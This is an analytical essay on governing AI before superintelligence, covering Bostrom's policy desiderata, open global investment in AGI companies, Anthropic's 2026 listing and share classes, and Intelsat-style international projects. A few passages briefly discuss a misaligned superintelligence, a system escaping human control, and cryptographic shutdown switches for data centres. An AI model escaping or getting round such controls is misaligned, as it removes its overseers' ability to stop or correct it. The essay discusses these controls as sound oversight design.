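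Population issues concern the creation of new minds. Developers might create digital minds that can suffer, possibly by accident during training, and mistreat them without noticing. Copying digital minds also creates the voting problem described earlier. One possible remedy is to require voters who copy themselves to split their vote with the copies, so that a thousand copies together would have no more voting power than the original had.

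Process concerns how people make decisions. Those in charge would need unusual wisdom and technical understanding, and would have to either act fast or slow development until their procedures could keep up. They would also have to rethink familiar principles. If an AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, consent would no longer show that a deal was fair. One suggestion is that consent might count only when the person had a qualified AI adviser. A label saying "this is an AI" would do little to protect people from such a system, so the chatbot rule could become inadequate during the intermediate stage.

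The paper offers only criteria and leaves concrete proposals to later research. Planners can use the criteria now to judge whether an interim arrangement moves the world in the right direction.

Some of them also matter in the nearer term. According to a reader's summary on LessWrong, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the points about allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution. Bostrom and colleagues say that even the mistreatment of digital minds, also on the list, could begin well before AI reaches human level.

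The method's weakness is that an arrow shows the direction of a goal but not how much it matters. Conditional stabilisation may require that someone be able to watch or control the whole world, while continuity is partly a warning against letting anyone acquire that much power. Someone who accepts both still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that decision brings back the moral and political disagreements that the method set aside.

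### The singleton

One way to stabilise the world would be to establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and how territory is allocated.

Under the definition, the agency can take any form, including an elected world parliament, a dictator or an AI system. A world government weak enough for rebels to overthrow would not be a singleton.

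Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend setting one up immediately, but they say the world might need a feasible option to establish one. They also mention narrower measures, such as intensive surveillance or suppressing the spread of dangerous technology. Their more immediate, modest advice is that scholars and philanthropists should put more into understanding global governance, including the possibilities for world government, and that policymakers should solve more of the coordination problems they already have, partly for practice. That work would suit the intermediate stage well, even though its ultimate purpose lies beyond that stage.

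A singleton itself would not count as an intermediate institution. It could block any challenge to its supremacy, so nobody could replace it without its consent. Creating one would therefore settle the long-run order, possibly while AI was still well short of superintelligence. Bostrom uses a level of capability to mark the end of the intermediate stage, but a political change like this could end it sooner.

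### Earlier names for the middle ground

Other researchers had noticed the gap between present problems and superintelligence before 2025. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described a dispute between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on the far more advanced AI that might come later. Few people argued for paying attention to anything in between.

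*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) describes "mid-term" effects, in which AI transforms societies by vastly changing capabilities, information and behaviour but remains mostly under human control. The definition depends on human control more than on dates, so the middle period ends when people lose control of AI or hand it over.

That boundary differs from Bostrom's. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed people would still fall within the mid-term as *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* describes it, but Bostrom's intermediate stage would be over. A weaker system that escaped control would end the mid-term before superintelligence arrived. Control may be more useful for institutions to watch, since officials can do little about a system that nobody controls, but it is harder to observe from outside than a test score.

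Parson and colleagues found few promising tools for planning in this range, so they proposed studying the people and organisations whose decisions shape AI, including their interests, information and reactions to one another. Like Bostrom's concern with incentive-compatibility, this approach starts from what powerful actors are likely to do, which is easier to study in advance than the technology.

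Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, proposed the hypothesis that the medium term matters by the standards of both presentists and futurists. This could easily have been false, because the period might be too uncertain to interest presentists and too undramatic to interest futurists. Baum looked at governance institutions, collective action, companies and the military, and found some support for the hypothesis, though some points were unclear. Continuity is most obvious in the military case, because some of the national security communities Baum describes were already following long-term AI and would probably stay involved throughout.

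The hypothesis concerns whether people should pay attention to the period, not what they should build for it. Baum left the importance of medium-term AI for its own sake to future work. Bostrom made an institutional proposal for a stage that others had mostly tried to get onto the research agenda.

### Whether the tests survive the objection

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the vocabulary itself. In their view, "near-term" and "long-term" run together four things that can vary separately:

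- capabilities, or how advanced the AI is;
- impacts, or how far into the future its effects reach;
- certainty, or how well people understand the issue;
- extremity, or how large the effects could be.

Each is a spectrum, and writers shift between them. One career guide, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. This confusion has also muddled arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat because experts in a survey didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon.

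Prunkl and Whittlestone object to treating points on several scales as if they formed one category, and adding an undefined third category called "intermediate" would do the same. They do want more work on the middle, such as how particular sectors might look in five to ten years and what problems AI could cause on the way to AGI.

The complaint applies only partly to the four tests because each addresses a separate question. The target test concerns capabilities, and the influence test concerns one kind of lasting impact. The replacement and feasibility tests concern features of an institution, so a scheme for classifying AI research has no equivalent. No test measures certainty or extremity, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether any of the arrangements deserves public money.

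The objection is more serious when a system's impact is out of proportion to its capability. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of its public or even its elites. Suppose a government installed such a system using the AI of 2026. A law against it would fail the test of target, because it deals with existing technology, yet it might do more than a chip inspectorate to determine who makes decisions about superintelligence. If an arrangement had to pass all four tests, planners would drop this law from their list for a poor reason.

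The four tests are sound as separate questions, but an institution or policy should not have to pass all of them to count as intermediate. The target test is enough to define the category. It follows Bostrom's text, and without it the category would include most of politics, since nearly every law on elections, policing or company ownership has some effect on who decides later. The test excludes some present rules with very long-lasting effects, which anyone planning for the intermediate stage should still monitor.

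### Agreement without shared reasons

People with different views of AI can still support the same policy. Stix and Maas call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a practical step while leaving the theoretical dispute open. It suits cases where people share an urgent problem and are unlikely to resolve their dispute soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. In AI policy, they suggest limits on military uses and measures against AI-generated disinformation, which people worried about today's harms and people worried about superintelligence could both support.

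The history of arms control shows that people can reach a limited agreement after a more ambitious plan has failed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons was never adopted. In the following decades, a group of scientists united behind the narrower aim of opposing defences against ballistic missiles, and built links with American policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their work helped to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. One success can't show that this method usually works, and the treaty was not permanent, as the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

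Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is a "stopgap", and that it can break without warning because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. Agreeing too early may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. Parties who agree only that developers should be "responsible" have agreed on almost nothing, so Stix and Maas want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

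Much intermediate governance will need agreements like this, because people who can't agree on what superintelligence would mean may still want the same inspectorate next year. The difficulty comes when the time comes to replace what they agreed on. For example, a trade union might back a moratorium on more capable AI to protect jobs, while a group of safety researchers backs it to gain time for safety work. Their reasons hardly matter while the moratorium lasts. But if the researchers become convinced that the next generation of systems is safe, they will want to lift it, and the union will want to keep it because its members would still lose their jobs. The original agreement gives them no way to settle this.

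## Open global investment in the companies that build AGI

Shareholders can own a company for different reasons and still share an interest in protecting it. A pension fund may want dividends and a foreign ministry may want influence, but both lose if a government seizes the business. Open global investment relies on this common interest to keep its support until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom treats the model as an ideal type, which real arrangements can resemble more or less closely, and illustrates it with an imaginary American company called AGI Corp.

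### How the model works

AGI Corp starts by listing its shares on a stock exchange, where people all over the world can buy them. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of states) buy them too. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may invest up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity also own a significant portion.

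The company then issues several classes of shares so that it can distribute profits and votes differently. Anyone might be able to buy ordinary shares, while shares with more votes might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The US government could use access to these shares in negotiations, for example to persuade other countries to restrict chip exports to a rival.

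Next, AGI Corp strengthens its charter. Its board could meet more often and have its own resources for checking on managers. The company could also register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That would give them more freedom to hold back a profitable product they thought harmful, although American law already gives ordinary boards considerable latitude.

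The host government regulates the company. It could ban an unsafe product, vet technical staff to prevent espionage, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met a safety standard. Bostrom's paper does not cover what these rules should be, because any ownership model would need them. His precedent is the defence industry, where the American government controls private companies closely without owning them. The government is their main customer, places officials in their plants, and can require them to put its orders first under the Defense Production Act.

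Finally, the company and the government make expropriation difficult. The government's promises to investors, described earlier, would also rule out punitive taxes. Keeping some assets abroad means that a seizure at home would capture only part of the business, but it weakens security, because every extra site with a copy of the model gives spies another target. Bostrom therefore limits dispersal to what is practicable given security needs. But American security officials would probably have a large say in that limit, even though dispersal is meant to protect investors from the American government.

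### Who gets the votes

Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He doesn't say how many shares each class would contain, so the split below is invented.

| Class | Shares, out of 100 | Votes per share | Total votes | Proportion of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 90 | 7.6% |
| B | 9 | 10 | 90 | 7.6% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84.7% |

Class C would receive 1 percent of the profits and carry about 85 percent of the votes. An investor with three-fifths of class C, or 0.6 percent of the company, could outvote all other shareholders combined.

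Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely distributed. Share classes make it easy to distribute profits without distributing votes, so a company could have millions of owners around the world and still be controlled by a handful of people. A government could also hold a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, which Bostrom regards as a form of soft nationalisation.

### One company or several

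In the single-company version, OGI-1, the host government helps AGI Corp pull ahead. It might subsidise the company, make it harder for competitors to get advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. In OGI-N, several companies compete and the government gives none of them this help. Bostrom does not favour either version.

Whether competition among AGI companies is desirable depends on what makes AGI dangerous. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence, the leading developer may need to stop for months to test its safeguards, and it will be reluctant to stop if a less careful competitor is close behind. Competition also makes a company's refusal to sell something harmful less effective, since another company may sell it instead.

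A different weakness of OGI-1 is that it could concentrate power in a company that the state has protected from competition, especially if a few people hold most of the votes. That makes it hard to accept the "low" rating for concentrating power that OGI-1 gets in a LessWrong summary of the model, which combines Bostrom's opinions with its writers' own.

Bostrom responds to worries about power by arguing that an OGI project goes ahead only if both the company and the host government favour it, whereas in a national project the government decides alone. If the two judged independently and each would wrongly approve a dangerous system 30 percent of the time, both would approve it only 9 percent of the time. Requiring both to approve would also block more safe systems. If each would wrongly refuse a safe system 20 percent of the time, at least one would refuse it 36 percent of the time.

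The benefit of having two vetoes disappears if the company and the government make the same mistakes. A company that depends on government contracts may be afraid to refuse what the government wants, and officials who own shares in the company may be reluctant to block its work. Under OGI-1, either party can stop the leading project, but under OGI-N, a company's refusal stops only its own work. Neither veto would stop a project in another country.

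### Is open investment more equal than a national project?

Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. He assumes that a nationalised project would give every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96.

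To see why, line up the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest and plot the fraction of the total that each successive group holds. The resulting line, called a Lorenz curve, stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people. It then rises in a straight line to 1 as the Americans are added. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

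*G* = 1 − 2*B* = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958

More generally, if a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*.

For open investment, Bostrom uses the world distribution of stock ownership. Standard databases don't measure its Gini coefficient, so he starts from the figure for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92 because financial assets are more concentrated. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares but about 35 percent of all wealth. By the formula above, coefficients in his range correspond to a world in which 8 to 10 percent of people share everything equally and the rest own nothing. OGI would therefore be roughly equivalent to doubling the group of owners.

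That is an improvement, but it depends on AGI Corp's shares being spread as widely as shares in general. If founders and early investors kept most of them, OGI could easily be more unequal than a national project. The estimate is also a poor guide to influence, because with the share classes in the example above, votes would be far more concentrated than profits. Even where each share has one vote, fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which people also choose somebody to decide for them.

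He argues that taxes would widen OGI's advantage, because governments around the world would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares. But a national project could also send money abroad, which the figure of 0.96 leaves out. The comparison should allow for redistribution in both cases or in neither. It also doesn't show who would gain from each model. An American with no savings would do better with an equal share of a national project, while a wealthy Brazilian would do better under OGI. A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares gets nothing in either calculation.

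### Shared shutdown keys

Foreign investors might also want a way to resist a seizure without going to court. Bostrom suggests giving each of *M* countries a cryptographic key for sending signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would keep running as long as at least *N* messages arrived.

Suppose nine countries have keys and the data centres need at least four messages to keep running. If five countries stop sending messages, four still arrive and work continues, but if a sixth stops, the data centres shut down. Any six countries can therefore halt the project, and no smaller group can. In general, halting it takes *M* − *N* + 1 countries, where *M* is the number of countries with keys and *N* is the number of messages needed. This matches Bostrom's example, in which any two-thirds of the countries could stop the data centres until they were satisfied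 that the company's host was respecting their contractual rights.

Raising the threshold would protect investors better but make it much easier for a small group to demand concessions. If the data centres needed seven messages, for example, any three countries could stop them.

The keys would work only if the American government couldn't bypass them. After seizing the buildings, it could order engineers to remove or replace the control system, so the keys might only delay the government. Washington would also have to agree beforehand to let foreigners switch off its most important computers, and investors probably already trust a government that would agree to that.

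### Property rights and treaties

Bostrom argues that foreigners would be safer as shareholders in an American company than as partners in an international project. He first cites the American promise of atomic cooperation with Britain, which the McMahon Act broke. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and the Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire of 1944, the cooperation was to end only if both countries agreed. Britain did not agree, and had to recreate the technology on its own at great expense.

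A treaty approved by the Senate gives more assurance, but Congress can still override it. Under the "last-in-time" rule, American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty, so the other country has no remedy in those courts. Some treaties also have no effect in American courts until Congress passes legislation to implement them, which it may never do.

By contrast, Congress cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation by ordinary statute, and foreign shareholders can also enforce it in court. Bostrom says the government has rarely overridden property rights, and that the exceptions were controversial. In 1935 the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the cancellation of contract clauses that promised payment in gold. Japanese Americans lost property during their wartime internment, and in 1988 Congress passed a law to pay each survivor $20,000.

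The last-in-time rule supports this argument better than the Quebec Agreement does. The Senate never ratified the agreement, which was a promise between two leaders, so its failure mainly shows that such promises are fragile. Comparing it with constitutional property rights means comparing one of the weakest kinds of international commitment with one of the strongest kinds of domestic protection.

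Another of Bostrom's examples points to a limit of property rights. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Sioux Nation exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota, but it seized the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this had been an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land back, and the unclaimed fund has grown to around $2 billion. Bostrom rightly presents this as a broken treaty. But the court also awarded compensation, the remedy on which his own model relies, and it came a century late and in a form the owners didn't want. A foreign government that had bought shares to gain a say over superintelligence might also find money a poor substitute for what it had lost.

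Any compensation might also be small. Courts usually base it on the market price at the time of the taking. If the American government seized AGI Corp shortly before an intelligence explosion, investors would be paid the price from before the explosion, and the government would keep the later increase in the company's value.

### Emergency powers and foreign-investment review

The government can also restrict foreign shareholders' rights without taking their shares. Bostrom acknowledges that it has frozen or seized foreign assets under the Trading with the Enemy Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, often with court review or compensation afterwards. Foreigners whose shares are frozen still own them on paper but may be unable to sell them, vote them or collect dividends. If the AI transition is fast, a one-year freeze could last until after it is over.

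The US government may stop foreign investors before they acquire any shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can block a foreign buyer who seeks control of an American company, and sometimes one who seeks only a large minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on condition that the buyer gives up votes or access to information. An attempt by China to buy 20 percent of AGI Corp, with voting rights, would be an obvious case for the committee to block. The Fifth Amendment would be little help to a blocked buyer, because it protects property and the buyer would not own the shares.

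The legal argument is strongest for small, passive shareholders from friendly countries and weakest for rival states, whose fears OGI most needs to calm. Bostrom responds by combining several protections, including treaties, data centres abroad and influential American co-investors. According to the summary on LessWrong, he also cites the high demand for American financial products such as bonds as evidence that investors still trust the United States to keep its commitments. This is weak evidence that it would respect foreign shareholders' voting rights in AGI companies, because bondholders expect only repayment, not a vote on a technology the Pentagon considers vital.

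A dispute in 2026 tested some of this. In late February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to remove safeguards from its AI model, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

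A company had refused the government, suffered for it and won in court, which is roughly what Bostrom's argument predicts. But the ruling took six months. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic was also trying to persuade officials to drop an export control on its models. The dispute shows that a government can seriously harm a developer's business while leaving its ownership alone. It doesn't show how courts would treat expropriation, because neither measure took anyone's shares.

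### How far ownership has widened

When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Large institutions from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake in the private companies, while most people could invest only indirectly. He noted several reasons to stay private, such as avoiding disclosures that would help competitors and reducing the risk that founders would lose control. But he expected private money to become harder to raise once a developer needed hundreds of billions of dollars.

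Two of the three have since gone public. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), listed in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's need for capital fits Bostrom's expectation. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

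OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of that year as the expected date. The company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

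Anthropic's offering widened ownership only somewhat. It sold about 7 percent of the company's outstanding shares, valued at the offer price. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20 percent of the offering was for retail investors, so they could get at most about 1.5 percent of the company this way. Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. One of them, the chipmaker TSMC, is based outside the United States. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. Ownership will probably widen further as existing holders become free to sell, in most cases within 180 days.

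Control has widened much less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share. The public can buy only class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the single class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic holds the single class T share and elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold class N shares, which normally have no votes.

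Each founder also owns ordinary shares with 1.6 percent of the total votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61 percent (50.1 plus seven times 1.6). Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to cast the class F vote. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of founders agrees, the class F share follows the split among class A voters, and that it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

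Class C shareholders in the worked example above owned 1 percent of the company, but the class F share gives control with no financial stake. A founder could therefore give away nearly all of their stock and still help decide the vote. Anthropic resembles OGI more in how it distributes money than in how it distributes control. It also partly meets Bostrom's hope that organisations with a public mission would own shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and the company has put about 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

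One argument for keeping control narrow is that shareholders who want quick profits might vote against a long safety pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, after the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure. The share structure makes it easier for him to resist investors, but it also means they couldn't do much if he changed his mind. OGI includes both wide control and protection for a company's mission, and Anthropic gave up most of the wide control to better protect its mission.

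### Objections and replies

One complaint about OGI, described earlier, is that it would legitimise windfalls for people who made AI more dangerous. The listing shows the sums involved. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, including options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The share price would have to rise about fiftyfold for a founder's whole holding to reach the trillion-dollar threshold of the extra tax that Bostrom suggested, so that tax would not affect today's fortunes. He also mentions a threshold of 1 percent of GDP, and nothing in the model prevents a lower one.

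Another reader of Bostrom's paper suggested "foom liability", an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Developers would be liable for the harm they risk causing in an intelligence explosion, and might have to buy insurance because the damages could exceed everything they own. This would suit OGI well because it would reduce the reward for recklessness while leaving careful investors' property intact.

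One commenter in the same discussion made a more damaging argument, that investors in a leading developer face a moral hazard because criticising it or lobbying for regulation could cost them a great deal of money. The shares that give senators and foreign ministers a reason to oppose expropriation would also give them a reason to oppose an expensive safety rule. Bostrom doesn't separate the two effects, and it is hard to see how an investment could produce only the first. Politicians could hold shares through funds they don't control, but they would still know that strict rules might make them poorer.

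A reader also raised corporate corruption, arguing that insiders could steer a company for their own benefit, perhaps by building a superintelligence that favoured them over other shareholders. The reader added that the profit motive can push employees to act against the public, as in the tobacco industry. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives also misuse their positions, so the objection counts against OGI only if companies are worse. When the reader suggested comparing data on corruption in the public and private sectors, Bostrom doubted that academic research would help much. He thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the people likely to run each kind of project.

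Bostrom's reply deals better with misuse of office than with the profit motive. A tobacco executive who sold more cigarettes was doing what shareholders wanted, and no anti-corruption rule would have stopped him. Bostrom's better answer is that governments could prohibit profitable activities that harm outsiders, or pay companies for socially useful ones. That answer depends on the host government's regulation, which his paper mostly leaves unspecified.

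On China, Bostrom answers partly by definition. He says that if global investors in a Chinese company had no reliable protection, the arrangement would not count as OGI. China's weaker property rights therefore make a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. This is consistent, but it weakens the case for OGI as a practical option. Bostrom prefers OGI to more ambitious international plans largely because it is more likely to happen, so he can't treat a low probability as a minor problem in his own model. OGI needs a host country with both a leading developer and courts that foreigners trust, and there may be only one.

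The last objection is that people without savings can't buy shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy them on poor people's behalf and decide democratically how to vote. Some countries have sovereign wealth funds that could do this. Many of the poorest countries have heavy debts instead, and buying volatile American stock would be a risky use of their money.

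Bostrom also considers whether a tiny indirect stake, or none at all, might be enough. If AGI made some people extremely rich, one slightly generous person who owned 1,000 galaxies could give away 0.1 percent of them and provide every human being with about ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this argument, because there may be other claimants to those resources, rich people may become less generous after such an upheaval, and some people care about having more than others. A government deciding whether to race for AGI would also find little reassurance in possible charity from others. It might prefer to hold shares, or to have a formal seat in a project that governments ran together.

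## International AGI projects and inspection agencies

Governments could ask for a seat in a body that builds AGI, or in one that inspects the companies and states building it. A body that builds AGI needs chips, engineers and a great deal of money, and if it succeeds, it may misuse the extremely powerful technology it has made. An inspectorate does not possess the technology, but it needs access to other people's data centres and records, and some way to deter cheating. It may also find violations that nobody acts on.

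### National and international builders

The simplest kind of public AGI project is a national one, often called a Manhattan Project for AGI. One government would buy or seize the leading laboratories, move their chips and staff to guarded sites, and fund the work publicly. The original Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the US Army took charge, so the model appeals to people who want speed and secrecy. It would also leave one government in control of the resulting AGI.

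A "CERN for AGI" would share the work of developing AGI among many countries. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. He sees the same problem in AI, where academic groups can no longer afford the largest training runs.

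CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, however much it pays, and publishes its results. Both practices suit physics, but in an AGI project, equal votes would give the United States no more say than New Zealand, and open publication would give the methods to everyone. CERN can also include rival states because its research has little military use. Belfield thinks the analogy fails here, and that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. The objection is weaker against smaller proposals that are also called "CERN for AI", such as a shared laboratory for safety research.

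An "Intelsat for AGI" would instead give each country votes in proportion to its investment. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. They meant the first agreement to be temporary, which makes Intelsat an unusually relevant precedent for intermediate governance.

### What happened to Intelsat

In 1964 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to run a commercial satellite system. Other Western countries could join largely on American terms or wait until they had satellites of their own.

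Under the interim agreement of August 1964, Comsat managed the satellites and held 61 percent of the investment and votes. Western European countries had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the other 8.5. Newcomers could take up to 17 percent between them, which would shrink every earlier holding in proportion, so Comsat could not fall below about 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61). A country or group needed 1.5 percent for a seat on the governing committee. On important questions, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own votes, so Comsat could block anything but needed some allies to pass important measures.

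The first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement was signed. Comsat had ordered it before the agreement existed, so the quick launch was due as much to the company as to the agreement.

The lasting agreements took much longer. Governments had hoped to have them in place by January 1970, but they didn't open the main negotiations until February 1969. They finished in 1971, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. Each member state now had one vote in an assembly. Votes on the board of governors still depended on investment, which depended on how much each country used the satellites, but no governor could normally cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Comsat gradually handed over management to Intelsat's own staff.

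In Intelsat, a dominant country accepted a temporary majority and later gave it up. But American security never depended on controlling the network, and the American lead was shrinking as Europeans learned to build satellites and rockets. A country whose lead in AGI was growing would have much less reason to negotiate. Intelsat also didn't bring in America's main rival, the Soviet Union, which founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971.

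### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty on this model. He says many of the details are almost certainly wrong, but he includes them to give people something specific to criticise.

Nine countries would be founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance in making chips, because MacAskill wants China to be willing to join later as an ordinary member. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy in, but only countries would vote.

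| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a representative on the board. The other founders would hold nearly 2 percent each on average, so most would probably qualify.

Non-members would be in good standing if they did not train frontier models without permission or attack members. They would get limited access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10 percent. Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, Malawi would get about 0.03 percent from the equal half and roughly 0.01 percent from the population half.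 That is more than a Malawian with no savings would get from OGI, provided the government passed it on. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

The voting rules need more work. Most decisions require a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which values it should follow, require two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. His draft treaty leaves out the founders' condition, so under the treaty the result could depend on whether non-voting shares count toward the total. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their non-voting shares were excluded, the American 52 percent of equity would carry at least 67.5 percent of the votes, enough for the United States to make every major decision alone.

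If countries in good standing had no vote but the count still ran to 100, a two-thirds majority would need 66.7 points. The nine founders hold 67 between them, so almost any founder could block a decision. A few words in the treaty would settle how votes are counted, but the choice determines whether the project restrains American power at all.

The project would hire one or more companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members could train models with more than 10^27 computing operations outside the project only if the project approved and could check that they were not building a system able to automate AI research. Half the data centres would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches to shut down the data centres, and the project would encrypt its models so that six of the nine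 founders would have to agree to unlock them.

These safeguards resemble the shutdown keys that Bostrom suggests for foreign investors, and they have a similar weakness. The project must decrypt a model to run it, and much of that would happen in the United States. MacAskill admits that the US government might reject the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy the ones it owns.

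The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop for a few months during an intelligence explosion without being overtaken. That benefit depends on the project actually stopping, and a board with an American majority might decide that it could not spare the time.

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members would have to agree on lasting arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This makes it a clearer example of an intermediate institution than OGI, which has no trigger for its replacement. But if superintelligence followed AGI within a year, the project could have superintelligence four years before members had to decide who should control it permanently.

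### How public projects compare with private ownership

Belfield ranks private, national and American-led allied AGI projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The ranks are his own judgements. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a project that never happens provides none of the benefits.

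Bostrom's strongest criticisms also concern feasibility. He expects an international agency to be slow to build and unwelcome to those now in power. MacAskill suggests beginning with a small group, as Intelsat did, and having a draft ready in case a crisis suddenly changes what governments will accept. The unusual events of 2026 make that advice look sensible. But Intelsat had Comsat, a company Congress created for the purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were not created for an international project. A company that failed to win the contract would lose its right to train frontier models, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would probably fight this in court.

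Pooling money is a weaker reason for a joint project than it seemed two years ago. In 2024, Belfield thought a trillion-dollar computing cluster would probably be too expensive for any company and require a state. Anthropic's spending commitments alone now come close to that sum, though not for a single cluster. The United States may therefore need little allied money, but it has a much greater need for allied factories because most of the supply chain for advanced chips is abroad.

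Belfield ranks a national project first for security and private companies last. The think tank RAND defines five security levels, and in 2024 no company met the third. A developer at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best state hackers. An allied project could put its most important work behind state-level protection, but every partner adds people who might leak. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation.

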